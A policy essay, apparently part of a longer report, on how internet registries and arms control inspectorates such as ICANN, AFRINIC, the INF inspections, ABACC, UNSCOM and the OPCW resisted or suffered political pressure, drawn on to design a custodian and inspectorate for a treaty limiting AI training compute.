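On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ukraine's deputy prime minister wrote to ICANN asking it to revoke the top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su (Fedorov, 2022). He also asked it to help cancel the certificates that browsers use to check websites in those domains, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC to withdraw the IP addresses of all its Russian members.

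ICANN refused two days later, explaining that other organisations issue the certificates and that independent operators maintain the root servers (reply reprinted in Zournas, 2022, *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!*). The second point was a little evasive, because the address on Fedorov's list belongs to a root server that ICANN itself runs. But switching off its copies of that server in Russia would have achieved little, since resolvers there could have used the other root servers.

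Removing .ru was technically possible, because PTI and Verisign change the root zone every day. ICANN refused because its policies require it to act on validated requests from authorised people inside the country concerned, and don't allow it to disconnect a country on its own initiative. It added that acting on one country's request about another's domain would permanently damage trust in the system.

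On 10 March, RIPE NCC (2022) refused to withdraw the addresses. It had no mandate to do so for political reasons, and it was bound by Dutch law and by policies its community had written. It also doubted that the measure would work. Network operators consult the registry when deciding how to route traffic, but deleting an entry doesn't cut anyone off and would mainly make it harder for everyone else to see where traffic came from.

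Ukraine had no power to give orders to either organisation. The United States and the Netherlands did, but neither ordered a disconnection, although both supported Ukraine. The refusals therefore show that the registries could resist a plea from a foreign government with a sympathetic cause, which is easier than resisting an order from their own government.

### Did refusing help Russia?

In *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services*, the registry's chairman, Kaufmann (2022), had already announced that it would take no position on wars or political disputes. Niels ten Oever, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected on the same mailing list. He wrote that the Russian military had registered its own networks with RIPE NCC, so the registry was helping to connect an army that was bombing Ukraine's communications. He thought this kind of neutrality assumed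 that both sides had equal power.

Ten Oever then joined a group that included a serving ICANN director and a RIPE NCC board member. In *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*, Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues (2022) agreed that most of what Ukraine wanted would fail or hurt the wrong people. Removing .ru would mainly affect Russian-speaking civilians, since military networks probably don't rely on foreign name servers. They proposed that a separate body publish a list of military and propaganda addresses, so that the registries would not have to judge Russia's conduct. Any network could choose to block the listed addresses, as networks already do with spammers.

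A more difficult complaint concerns addresses in occupied Ukraine. *Weaponization of stolen IP addresses*, an article by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform, quotes a member of parliament who says that Russians tortured network operators in Kherson for their passwords and then had RIPE NCC re-register the addresses. This is one side's account, and the article also reports that RIPE NCC denies working directly with sanctioned entities. The network monitoring company Kentik has separately identified dozens of registration changes that made Ukrainian addresses appear Russian, though the changes alone don't show who was coerced. RIPE NCC introduced a voluntary registry lock to help protect members. Without a protection like this, if a registry accepts any request with the right password, anyone who forces an operator to reveal the password can change the registration.

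EU sanctions law also limits RIPE NCC's neutrality. The registry asked the Dutch government for a permanent exemption after learning that some Iranian and Syrian members were probably on the sanctions list. According to Ukrinform, the Dutch foreign ministry decided that IP addresses count as economic resources and that it had no legal basis for a blanket exemption.

RIPE NCC now freezes the registrations of sanctioned holders, who can keep using their addresses but can't transfer them or get more. It applies the same limits to holders whose sanctions status it can't establish. In July 2026, RIPE NCC (2026) listed 25 holders as frozen and 16 as "on hold" because it could not complete its checks. Of these 41 holders, 32 were Iranian and four were Russian. Two Iranian members on hold accounted for about 90 per cent of the 4.8 million addresses affected, so most of the addresses belonged to organisations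 that RIPE NCC had not confirmed were sanctioned. US sanctions don't bind RIPE NCC, but they affect its ability to take payments from some members because they influence Dutch banks.

RIPE NCC resisted Ukraine's request but obeys the EU, so Iran could fairly say that the registry is not neutral between Iran and Europe. The damage is small because a freeze leaves the network running, and a freeze can also be ineffective. *One Step Ahead*, by the security company Recorded Future, describes how the hosting firm Stark Industries could rebrand and move its infrastructure because it kept control of its addresses. But if State B's data centre needed regular licences from a custodian in the Netherlands, a similar freeze on new licences would shut it down.

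### California and the sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports internet standards and access, agreed to sell the Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, to the private equity firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. Around ten million domains ended in .org, many of them belonging to charities. ICANN had removed the cap on their prices a few months earlier, and opponents feared that a profit-seeking owner would raise prices or give in to demands for censorship. Ethos offered to limit price rises for several years.

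The sale needed ICANN's consent. In January 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervises charities in the state, asked ICANN for documents about it. On 15 April he urged ICANN to reject the sale, citing the buyer's opaque ownership and the debt the registry would have to carry. He warned that his office would take whatever action was necessary. ICANN's board postponed its decision, then refused consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that answered to investors, and to the $360 million of debt.

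Becerra could investigate ICANN or take it to court, and his letter arrived just as the board was deciding. The letter was not an order, and the board might have refused even without it, because charities and members of Congress had protested for months. The Empowered Community did not make the decision.

The outcome was probably good for charities, but it is a worrying precedent for a body that has to serve rival states, because another attorney general could use the same powers for a worse purpose. ICANN was also easier to influence over .org than over .ru. It had to judge whether the .org sale was acceptable, which gave anyone with power over ICANN a reason to use it, whereas in 2022 it could point to a policy that didn't allow what Ukraine wanted.

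### AFRINIC in the courts

One customer's litigation in the courts of Mauritius was the main cause of AFRINIC's paralysis, and it did not require a government's help. AFRINIC serves a whole continent, but Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues (2026) point out in *AfriNIC* that it is a Mauritian company with no international immunity.

The customer is Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng. From 2013, AFRINIC allocated it about 6.3 million older-format (IPv4) addresses. Few unused IPv4 addresses remain, so holders can sell or lease them. At €35 each, the lower of the prices Ukrinform quotes, the company's addresses would be worth about €220 million, although large blocks may sell for less. That is more than thirty times AFRINIC's annual revenue, so the company could afford a long legal fight.

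In 2021 AFRINIC decided that Cloud Innovation had broken its agreement, and moved to end its membership and reclaim the addresses. Cloud Innovation obtained a court order to stop this. According to Sookun's *AFRINIC The decision to end Cloud Innovation Ltd's membership*, it also took action against AFRINIC's bank accounts, which AFRINIC could not use for some months. The list in AFRINIC's *Court Cases* had more than 30 entries by the end of that year.

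The order protecting the addresses was reasonable, because a registry can make mistakes and a network that loses its addresses may lose its customers before a trial begins. Freezing the accounts was much more harmful, because it threatened service to every other member to protect one member.

AFRINIC lost its working board in 2022, and lawsuits blocked elections for a new one. On 12 September 2023 a judge appointed an official receiver to run the company and organise elections. AFRINIC appealed. The Supreme Court of Mauritius' *African Network Information Centre (AfriNIC) Ltd v Cloud Innovation Ltd & Anor* (2024) records Cloud Innovation's objection that AFRINIC's attorney had no standing to act for it. The appeal failed after 13 months. AFRINIC's *Court Update* reports that the October 2024 ruling gave the receiver two months to hold the elections. He missed that deadline, and Gowtamsingh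 Dabee replaced him as receiver in February 2025, according to ISPA's *AFRINIC Recent developments impacts and risks* (2025), a briefing from South Africa's internet providers.

Dabee held an election on 23 June 2025 but annulled it because some voters appeared to have used irregular powers of attorney, the documents that let one person vote for another. ISPA's later *AFRINIC Crisis Update for Stakeholders* (2025) says members had needed notarised statements just to register for online voting. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) argues that the dispute was really about control of the new board, and accuses a campaign group linked to Lu Heng of trying to sway, and sometimes buy, votes.

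In July 2025 Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind AFRINIC up, arguing that only a liquidation under court supervision could protect the networks that depended on the registry. The Mauritian prime minister then had AFRINIC designated a "declared company", and the president released a sitting Supreme Court judge from other duties to inspect it, as L'Express reported. Mauritius seems to have wanted to save the registry, but its ministers as well as its judges were now deciding the future of a body that serves more than fifty countries.

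A second election in September 2025 produced a board, but it had to share power with the receiver because Cloud Innovation opposed his discharge. In March 2026 AFRINIC reported that the company was also challenging the directors' appointments and trying to stop new address allocations, which the receiver had been approving. In August the board appointed Mike Silber as chief executive, starting in January 2027, but it needed the receiver's consent, as Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) notes.

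AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation disagree about whether Cloud Innovation is a full member of AFRINIC, a status that could carry a vote on directors. On 9 October 2026 Cloud Innovation appeared as a full member on the official company register. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, while AFRINIC cites an oral ruling eight days later that described Cloud Innovation as "simply a resource member". The receiver has demanded that the registrar delete the entry.

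The winding-up case is also unresolved. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, published in November 2026, cites an unnamed Supreme Court judge who expects the case to return to court in February 2027.

AFRINIC kept its records and continued to issue addresses through much of this, and it was never short of money. Its 2025 accounts report $20.4 million in cash, about four times its operating costs for the year. But in 2021 it had trouble accessing its money. A treaty custodian would therefore need accounts in several countries, since one court could otherwise freeze its whole reserve, however large.

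It would also need a successor. The internet's original rules for recognising a regional registry did not explain how to replace one that failed. The registries have been drafting new rules, and the final draft reached their executive council in 2026, according to AFRINIC's *Latest News & Announcements (2026)*. If such rules had existed in 2021, Cloud Innovation would have found it harder to present liquidation as the only orderly solution.

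### Twelve operators and no rule for replacing them

The twelve organisations that publish the root zone have no common owner or funder, and no agreed procedure for appointing, funding or removing an operator. Huston (2025), in *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*, recounts how Jon Postel chose the early operators informally for their interest, skill and location, without contracts or payment. There are only 13 named servers because a standard 512-byte reply could hold only 13 names and addresses. Each operator now runs many copies of its server around the world at its own expense.

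A committee of operators asked for formal rules in 2018. A working group published its model for public comment in August 2025. It proposed a new secretariat and a council to oversee the operators. Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, was disappointed with the model. He had attended the group as a liaison from the internet's main standards body. The model didn't settle where the secretariat would be incorporated, what it would cost or who would pay. It covered relations with ICANN in one sentence and left the future council to decide how to appoint and remove operators.

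Huston blames this partly on the group's membership. Every operator had insisted on its own seat, so any plan that threatened the existing operators had little chance. He concedes that the group may have been unable to agree on anything stronger.

Even this cautious plan alarmed some supporters of American control. In March 2026, the lawyer Michael Palage warned in CircleID's *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?* that the council could remove the three root servers run by NASA, the Defense Department and the US Army. He thought the Trump administration might respond by trying to take back the IANA functions. Milton Mueller replied in the comments that the three were historical leftovers and that the military's servers were among the worst performers. He added that calling them American infrastructure would encourage China, India and Russia to demand root servers of their own. The proposal was then still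 before ICANN's board.

The dispute suggests that a treaty should set its rule for removing operators before anyone is appointed. Once a state has a seat, it will treat any removal rule as a threat to that seat.

The root servers have nevertheless stayed neutral without such a rule, mainly because each operator has little power. It only copies a signed file that others write. If it refuses to serve a country, resolvers there can query the other eleven operators. Huston would go further and have every resolver keep its own copy of the root zone and check it against a signed hash, so that it wouldn't matter who supplied the copy. Google's public service already does this.

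### How far a narrow task protects a custodian

A custodian with a narrow, mechanical task can refuse a request from someone powerful without judging their cause. ICANN didn't have to decide who was right about the war in Ukraine, because under its rules it only had to check whether an authorised person in Russia had requested the change.

Suppose State A invades a neighbour, and State B asks the third-party custodian to stop renewing the licences for A's chips. If the agreement lets the custodian withhold licences "in the interests of peace", the custodian must take a side and will lose the other side's trust. If the custodian must renew them unless a separate panel has found that A broke the training limit, it can refuse B's request by citing the agreement. Its position is stronger still if it holds only hashes, because nobody can pressure it to withhold licences it doesn't have.

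Mechanical rules can also favour whoever is prepared to use force. If A's troops seize a data centre in a third country and obtain its passwords, a register that accepts any correctly signed transfer will record the stolen chips as A's property. The parties should agree in advance that, after a seizure, the register will record where the chips are but mark their ownership as disputed. Someone must still judge whether a seizure has occurred, and whether a failed check was fraud or a computer error. The custodian should leave those decisions to a separate panel, much as Groothuis and colleagues wanted to keep decisions about sanctions out of the registries. The rivals would then put pressure on the panel, but it could not alter the evidence even if it were biased.

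AFRINIC's routine work is about as mechanical as RIPE NCC's, but that didn't protect it. Its troubles began when it judged the conduct of a customer, Cloud Innovation, and tried to take back the company's addresses. They lasted because one country's courts controlled AFRINIC's accounts, elections and legal existence. Immunity from those courts would have prevented much of the damage, but it would also have left Cloud Innovation with no way to challenge a wrong decision. A treaty body with immunity therefore needs its own tribunal, where a state can contest a decision without being able to stop the body's other work.

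Having many independent operators protects records from capture better than it protects powers such as licensing. If twelve organisations in different countries each kept a copy of the chip register or the list of hashes, A would gain nothing by capturing one of them. But if each could also issue chip licences on its own, A would need only one friendly operator to keep its chips running after it broke the agreement.

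## Should rivals inspect each other or share one inspectorate?

ICANN and the address registries are go-betweens, and AFRINIC's years in court show how much can go wrong with one. Two rival states may not need a go-between. When two countries have agreed to limit their weapons, they have nearly always sent their own people to inspect each other.

### Checking industry and checking rivals

Nuclear inspectors do two different jobs, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) observes that AI writers often conflate them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects a country's civilian reactors and fuel plants to make sure that nobody diverts enough nuclear material to make a weapon. Arms control inspectors check whether rivals are keeping an agreement, such as a limit on the number of missiles each may deploy.

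An AI verification body's job would depend on the agreement's terms. If States A and B each promise to keep every training run below 10²⁶ operations, that is an arms control agreement. If they also want a hundred other countries to keep their data centres below that limit, someone has to check civilian industry around the world, which is work similar to the IAEA's. Verification would also be closer to the IAEA's work if the agreement required each government to license its own AI companies and let outsiders confirm that the regulator missed nothing.

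Even the limit between A and B raises a problem similar to the IAEA's, because most of what A's data centre does is legal. Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a short study that Uppsala University published in June 2026, that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector who finds a training run therefore has to measure it. If the agreement bans dangerous abilities instead of large runs, the inspector also has to judge what the model can do, and A is unlikely to accept that judgement from an employee of State B. A limit on operations suits rival inspectors better because both sides can check the calculation.

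### American inspectors at a Soviet missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It relied on party-on-party inspection, in which treaty members inspect each other directly. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors around the clock beside one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years.

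The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official US history, explains why American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar railcars. Their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres (2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25), and the inspectors needed to detect that difference inside a closed canister. The United States made no such lookalike, but it let Soviet inspectors live near a plant at Magna, Utah, that had produced rocket motors for the banned Pershing II, for the sake of reciprocity.

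Neither team could enter the plant it was watching. The Americans worked from a compound 50 yards from the main gate. They measured every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile and patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. They planned to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure a missile's second stage inside its canister, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. These measures let them check whether a banned missile was leaving without learning how the Soviet Union built the permitted ones.

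Cankaya's network taps apply the same idea to the cables that leave a data centre. But monitoring the exits is less useful at a data centre than at a missile factory. The Soviet army couldn't use an SS-20 until it left the factory, whereas a forbidden training run takes place inside the building, and someone could carry the finished model out on a pocket-sized drive. State B would also have to account for the computation done inside.

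Both sides kept the inspection evidence. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, an inspector and an escort from the inspected side signed each measurement as they took it. Escorts took any photographs with cameras that made two instant prints, one for each side. The inspected side could add written comments to the inspectors' report, and each government kept a copy. Neither could secretly change the record later, because the other had a copy with the same signatures. A and B could do this digitally, without a custodian, by each signing every inspection record with its own key.

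Each government drew its own conclusions from these records. If they disagreed, either could call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, but the commission consisted of the two governments, so it could settle a dispute only if both agreed.

The most serious dispute at Votkinsk came in early 1990, when Soviet officials objected to CargoScan's data storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that on 1 March the officials refused to let the Americans scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the plant. The railcar stood under constant watch in a building in the American compound until 9 March, when the Soviet side removed it and two more railcars left unscanned. The Americans looked inside the first railcar's canister and inspected the other two railcars by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister,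 and each government sent a team of experts to the plant. After five days together, the teams agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other without outside help. Both wanted the treaty to succeed, and each had inspectors living in the other's country, so a government that harassed foreign inspectors could expect its own to be harassed in return. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, so the American commanders regularly flew to Utah to check on it.

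Reciprocity works less well once one side no longer values the agreement. The INF Treaty's resident inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and called a meeting of the treaty's old commission (Arms Control Law, *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute*, 2016). The two countries never settled the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

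New START, a later treaty on long-range weapons, broke down in a similar way. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, describe how Russia refused to resume inspections after a pandemic pause and stopped attending the treaty's commission, which decided by consensus. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors that June. Both said they would respect the warhead limits, but neither could inspect the other to check. Missile arsenals change slowly enough for governments to tolerate such a gap for a while, but in the running example, A could finish a forbidden training run 29 days after B's inspectors went home.

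### Inspectors who belong to neither side

In an institutional inspectorate, the inspectors work for an international organisation. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Leklem and Maheshwari. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 inspectors to check compliance with a chemical weapons ban that binds 193 states.

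A shared inspectorate keeps the evidence, and its staff make the first assessment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares three streams of information on each country, roughly once a year: what the state declares, what inspectors and instruments collect, and information from open sources or other governments. To go unnoticed, a false declaration has to agree with two other streams that the state doesn't control. The IAEA keeps the declarations confidential, which makes states more willing to submit them. The third stream helps to uncover secret sites, but because it includes tips from other states, an accused government can say that its enemies supplied the case against it.

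Politicians and diplomats decide how to respond to inspectors' findings. IAEA staff report to a Board of Governors with 35 member countries, 13 of which have guaranteed seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, as Wasil and colleagues explain. The Board can refer a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In the OPCW, one state can request a "challenge inspection" of another, which may not refuse. But Leklem and Maheshwari write that states have not used this right when a great power backed the suspect.

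These procedures are weakest against the countries most likely to be parties to an AI agreement. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution, including one against themselves. A finding by an AI inspectorate's board could not force a great power to comply, though it might still persuade other countries to stop selling it chips.

### Brazil and Argentina's joint agency

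Brazil and Argentina combined the two approaches. In 1990 each country's nuclear programme worried the other. They first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's facilities, with no new organisation, as one of their officials recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, instead.

Brazilian inspectors still go to Argentina and Argentine inspectors to Brazil, usually together with the IAEA. According to ABACC, they collect their equipment and metal seals from ABACC before each visit. Afterward they write a report, return unused seals and enter their data in ABACC's database. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo et al., 2024) counts about 50 inspectors from each country, none of them permanent employees. ABACC's technical staff review each report, so it has to be detailed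 enough for someone else to follow up. In 2023 ABACC made about 167 inspections and visits, and inspectors applied or replaced 862 seals.

Under the four-way agreement between Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), ABACC keeps the central accounts of nuclear material and sends the IAEA monthly updates and its inspection reports. The IAEA also takes its own measurements. Both agencies sample the same randomly chosen items at the same time, and each must reach its own conclusion. Brazil would therefore have to fool or corrupt both the Argentine inspectors and the IAEA to hide missing uranium.

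If Brazil or Argentina considers a plant's design especially sensitive, it can keep the documents on its own premises or at ABACC, provided that they remain available for further examination. The IAEA must be prepared to examine them there. Cankaya's sealed test room would similarly let A keep its readable training data at home.

When the figures don't match, ABACC tells the national authority concerned. If the discrepancy remains unexplained, it can go to ABACC's governing commission, which informs the country involved. A country that has broken the agreement must correct the breach. Separately, the IAEA's Board can report a country to the Security Council after finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that no uranium was diverted, even without proof of diversion. The country first gets a chance to reassure the Board, but it cannot challenge that finding before the five-member tribunal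 that settles other disputes. The Board can also demand urgent action during a dispute.

This standard of proof would suit an AI agreement well because State A would gain nothing by losing an incriminating log. But an honest operator with a broken disk could receive the same finding, so the chance to offer reassurance matters.

ABACC's rules are also easy to update because the two countries put the basic principles in the treaty and left the detailed procedures to the governing commission, which can revise them without a new treaty. The INF commission had a similar power. Leklem and Maheshwari expect AI's abilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would need this power more than either body did.

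Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, call the model a success after more than 3,500 inspections, but it has had favourable conditions. According to NTI, Argentine and Brazilian delegations visited each other's uranium enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, so the countries had begun to trust each other before the agency existed. Neither is publicly known to have faced a finding of non-compliance since. ABACC is good evidence that neighbours on improving terms can run crossed inspections for thirty years, but much weaker evidence about how those inspections would survive a serious accusation.

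### What 99 inspection mechanisms can show

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre invited more than 20 teams to spend two days searching its database of arms control agreements for lessons about AI. Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. They found that 95 per cent of the mechanisms in bilateral treaties relied on the parties to verify each other, while 47.4 per cent of those in multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also examined 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements.

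| Type of agreement | Party-on-party | Institutional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| All | 78 | 21 | 99 |

One explanation is practical, since two states need only two sets of inspectors, but the 193 members of the OPCW would need 37,056 sets if they all inspected one another. Leklem and Maheshwari add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. They consider the precedent for institutional inspectors in a multilateral AI treaty strong and propose a new organisation to employ them. The table gives only moderate support for using institutional inspectors, because slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms were still party-on-party.

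Many of the mechanisms come from the same treaty, and many of the bilateral treaties come from the same two governments, which reused what had worked before. The difference between 5 and 47 per cent would be far too large to blame on chance if states had made 99 separate decisions, but the sample may contain only a handful of independent choices between rivals. It also covers only what negotiators chose, so it can't show whether a different kind of inspectorate would have caught more cheating. The safest reading is that pairs of states have usually preferred to inspect each other, and that anyone proposing a third party for A and B should have a reason to do otherwise.

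Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors that send back data, at eight to nine times the party-on-party rate. A permanent organisation can maintain equipment for decades, which may explain the difference. But with only 21 institutional mechanisms, a single case can change the ratio substantially. If seven of those 21 used remote monitoring and three of the 78 party-on-party ones did, the ratio would be 8.7, and one more party-on-party case would cut it to 6.5. Votkinsk had television cameras and infrared sensors at the gate, so rivals can evidently run such equipment themselves.

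Chennery and colleagues found that institutions handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. This fits the view that states want a third party to inspect when one of them makes an accusation. Thirteen cases are too few to settle the question, and governments may not be willing to use a right to request such inspections, even though it is easy to write into a treaty.

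### Do two AI powers need a third party?

The first argument against a third-party inspectorate is that rivals have accepted intensive verification from each other. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored treaties from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification, using features such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest, with START I at 58.7, New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which binds many countries and has no inspectors, scored 18.8. Miars and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry, because each superpower had the same reasons to demand access and the same means of insisting on it.

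A and B would have that symmetry. B would trust its own engineers more than anyone a third party could hire, and without a shared inspectorate, there would be no third party to leak A's secrets or come under pressure from its host state. Cryptography may also reduce the need for an intermediary. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could run agreed checks on their private data and prove the results to each other without revealing the data.

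The scores measure what treaties provide for, however, and New START came second even though its inspections never resumed after 2020. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which the IAEA carried out inspections, came fourth with 48.8. Third-party inspectors can evidently get deep access if powerful states insist on it. A cryptographic proof about A's declared data doesn't rule out chips that A never declared, and it still has to run on hardware that B trusts.

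The best argument for a third party is that A and B would need other countries to restrict chip sales and to stop companies from moving large training runs abroad. Those countries would want to know that A and B were keeping to the limit, and few would take the word of either. If B accused A of cheating, each country's allies would probably side with it. When the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, Russia denied it, and there was no neutral inspectorate to examine the missile.

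Records signed by both sides solve part of this problem, since any country can check two signatures. But A can refuse to sign the most important record, the one that incriminates it. Outsiders would then see only B's signature, and B could have invented the document. A third party at the inspection could confirm what the inspectors measured and that A had refused to sign.

For the running example, ABACC's arrangement therefore looks better than either mutual inspection or a shared inspectorate alone. A and B would inspect each other's data centres, while a small neutral team worked alongside them, took its own samples and announced whether it could verify the limit. B would not have to rely on the neutral team's competence or honesty, because it would have its own inspectors' measurements. The neutral team might also be able to stay if A and B expelled each other's inspectors, provided the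 agreement gave it its own equipment and right of access.

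## Why have states stopped trusting inspectorates, and what protects against it?

The neutral team could stay in both countries' data centres only while A and B each believed that it wasn't working for the other. Since the 1990s, spying, political pressure, hacking and air strikes on inspected sites have caused problems for inspectorates. Some remedies are much better than others.

### American antennas in a UN inspectorate

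After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts lent by governments, and on the United States for aerial photographs and eavesdropping equipment.

In January 1999, American newspapers reported that Washington had used UNSCOM's work to study Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the services' coded radio messages, but said that UNSCOM had asked for it and that UN resolutions called for such help. American officials gave the parts about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy and kept the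 rest. They blamed Iraq for using the same people to guard its illicit weapons and its leader.

That defence has some force, but it doesn't cover what the Washington Post reported in March. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the newspaper described how American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. This spying had nothing to do with banned weapons, and the newspaper reported that UNSCOM didn't know about it. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

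The 1999 reports made Iraq's cooperation with UNSCOM much harder to restore, but they didn't end it, since Iraq had already banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October. Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished, and the Security Council replaced it at the end of 1999.

A UN panel had meanwhile recommended that inspectors should be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan, and that monitoring should be used only to carry out the Council's resolutions. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so this was largely the inspectors' own advice.

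The advice about loyalty was good, but UN employees could have carried the rigged equipment into Iraq without knowing what was inside. An AI treaty also needs a rule that no state may supply and install a device alone. States A and B could each take apart one unit chosen at random from a batch, then let the inspectors install the rest.

The United States held the full recordings of the intercepts and decided what UNSCOM could see, so an AI verification body needs a rule about where information goes. State B's intelligence service should be free to send the body tips, but the body should never ask B to collect anything inside state A's data centre, and B should get nothing in return except the findings every party receives.

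### How the United States removed the OPCW's director

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. Its member states reappointed him by acclamation in 2000 for a second four-year term, due to end in May 2005. In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation, accusing him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. After the motion failed, the United States called for a special session of the Conference, in which all member states can vote. The Conference dismissed him on 22 April with immediate effect.

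The two bodies reached different results partly because they count votes differently (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*). The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Conference needs two-thirds of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count.

| Body | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed | Result | Result under the other body's rule |
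|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council (41 members) | 17 | 5 | 18 | 28 | Failed | Passed, with 77% of votes cast |
| Conference | 48 | 7 | 43 | 37 | Passed | Failed, with less than half of the states taking part |

Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. He alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW replied that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, because a director-general is not a staff member and his dismissal was a political decision.

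The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, rejected both arguments. The judges held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the motives are political. They found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague. Member states could dismiss a director for grave misconduct, but only after he had defended himself before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal did not rule on the alleged threat, although it found that the Conference had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States.

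The OPCW had to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, less what it had paid him when he left, plus €50,000 in moral damages and €5,000 in costs. He had not asked for his job back. By his account, the OPCW found a successor within two months, while the judgment took almost fifteen.

The head of an inspectorate is usually protected by a fixed term and legal review. Bustani had both, and they got him compensation but didn't keep him in office. Having to pay three years' salary would not deter a government that wanted to remove an awkward director. Legal review hasn't become faster since then. Kanth (2026), in *ILO tribunal rules against WTO in ex-DDGs contract dispute*, reports that the same tribunal has ordered the World Trade Organization to compensate two deputy heads, almost five years after a new director-general took office and ended their contracts.

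An AI treaty should therefore keep the inspectorate's head in office until an independent panel has heard the case. For serious accusations, the panel could suspend the head on full pay and hand the job to a deputy approved in advance by both sides. The head's contract should also name the court that hears disputes. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, added such a clause in 1999, and a similar one would have spared Bustani the argument over jurisdiction.

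### Russian officers in The Hague

On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped a Russian military intelligence team that was trying to get into the wi-fi network at the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch civilian intelligence service and Britain helped, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Netherlands expelled four Russian officers. The head of Dutch military intelligence said the OPCW's security had not been breached, according to DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018) reports that Russia dismissed its accusers as living in a fantasy.

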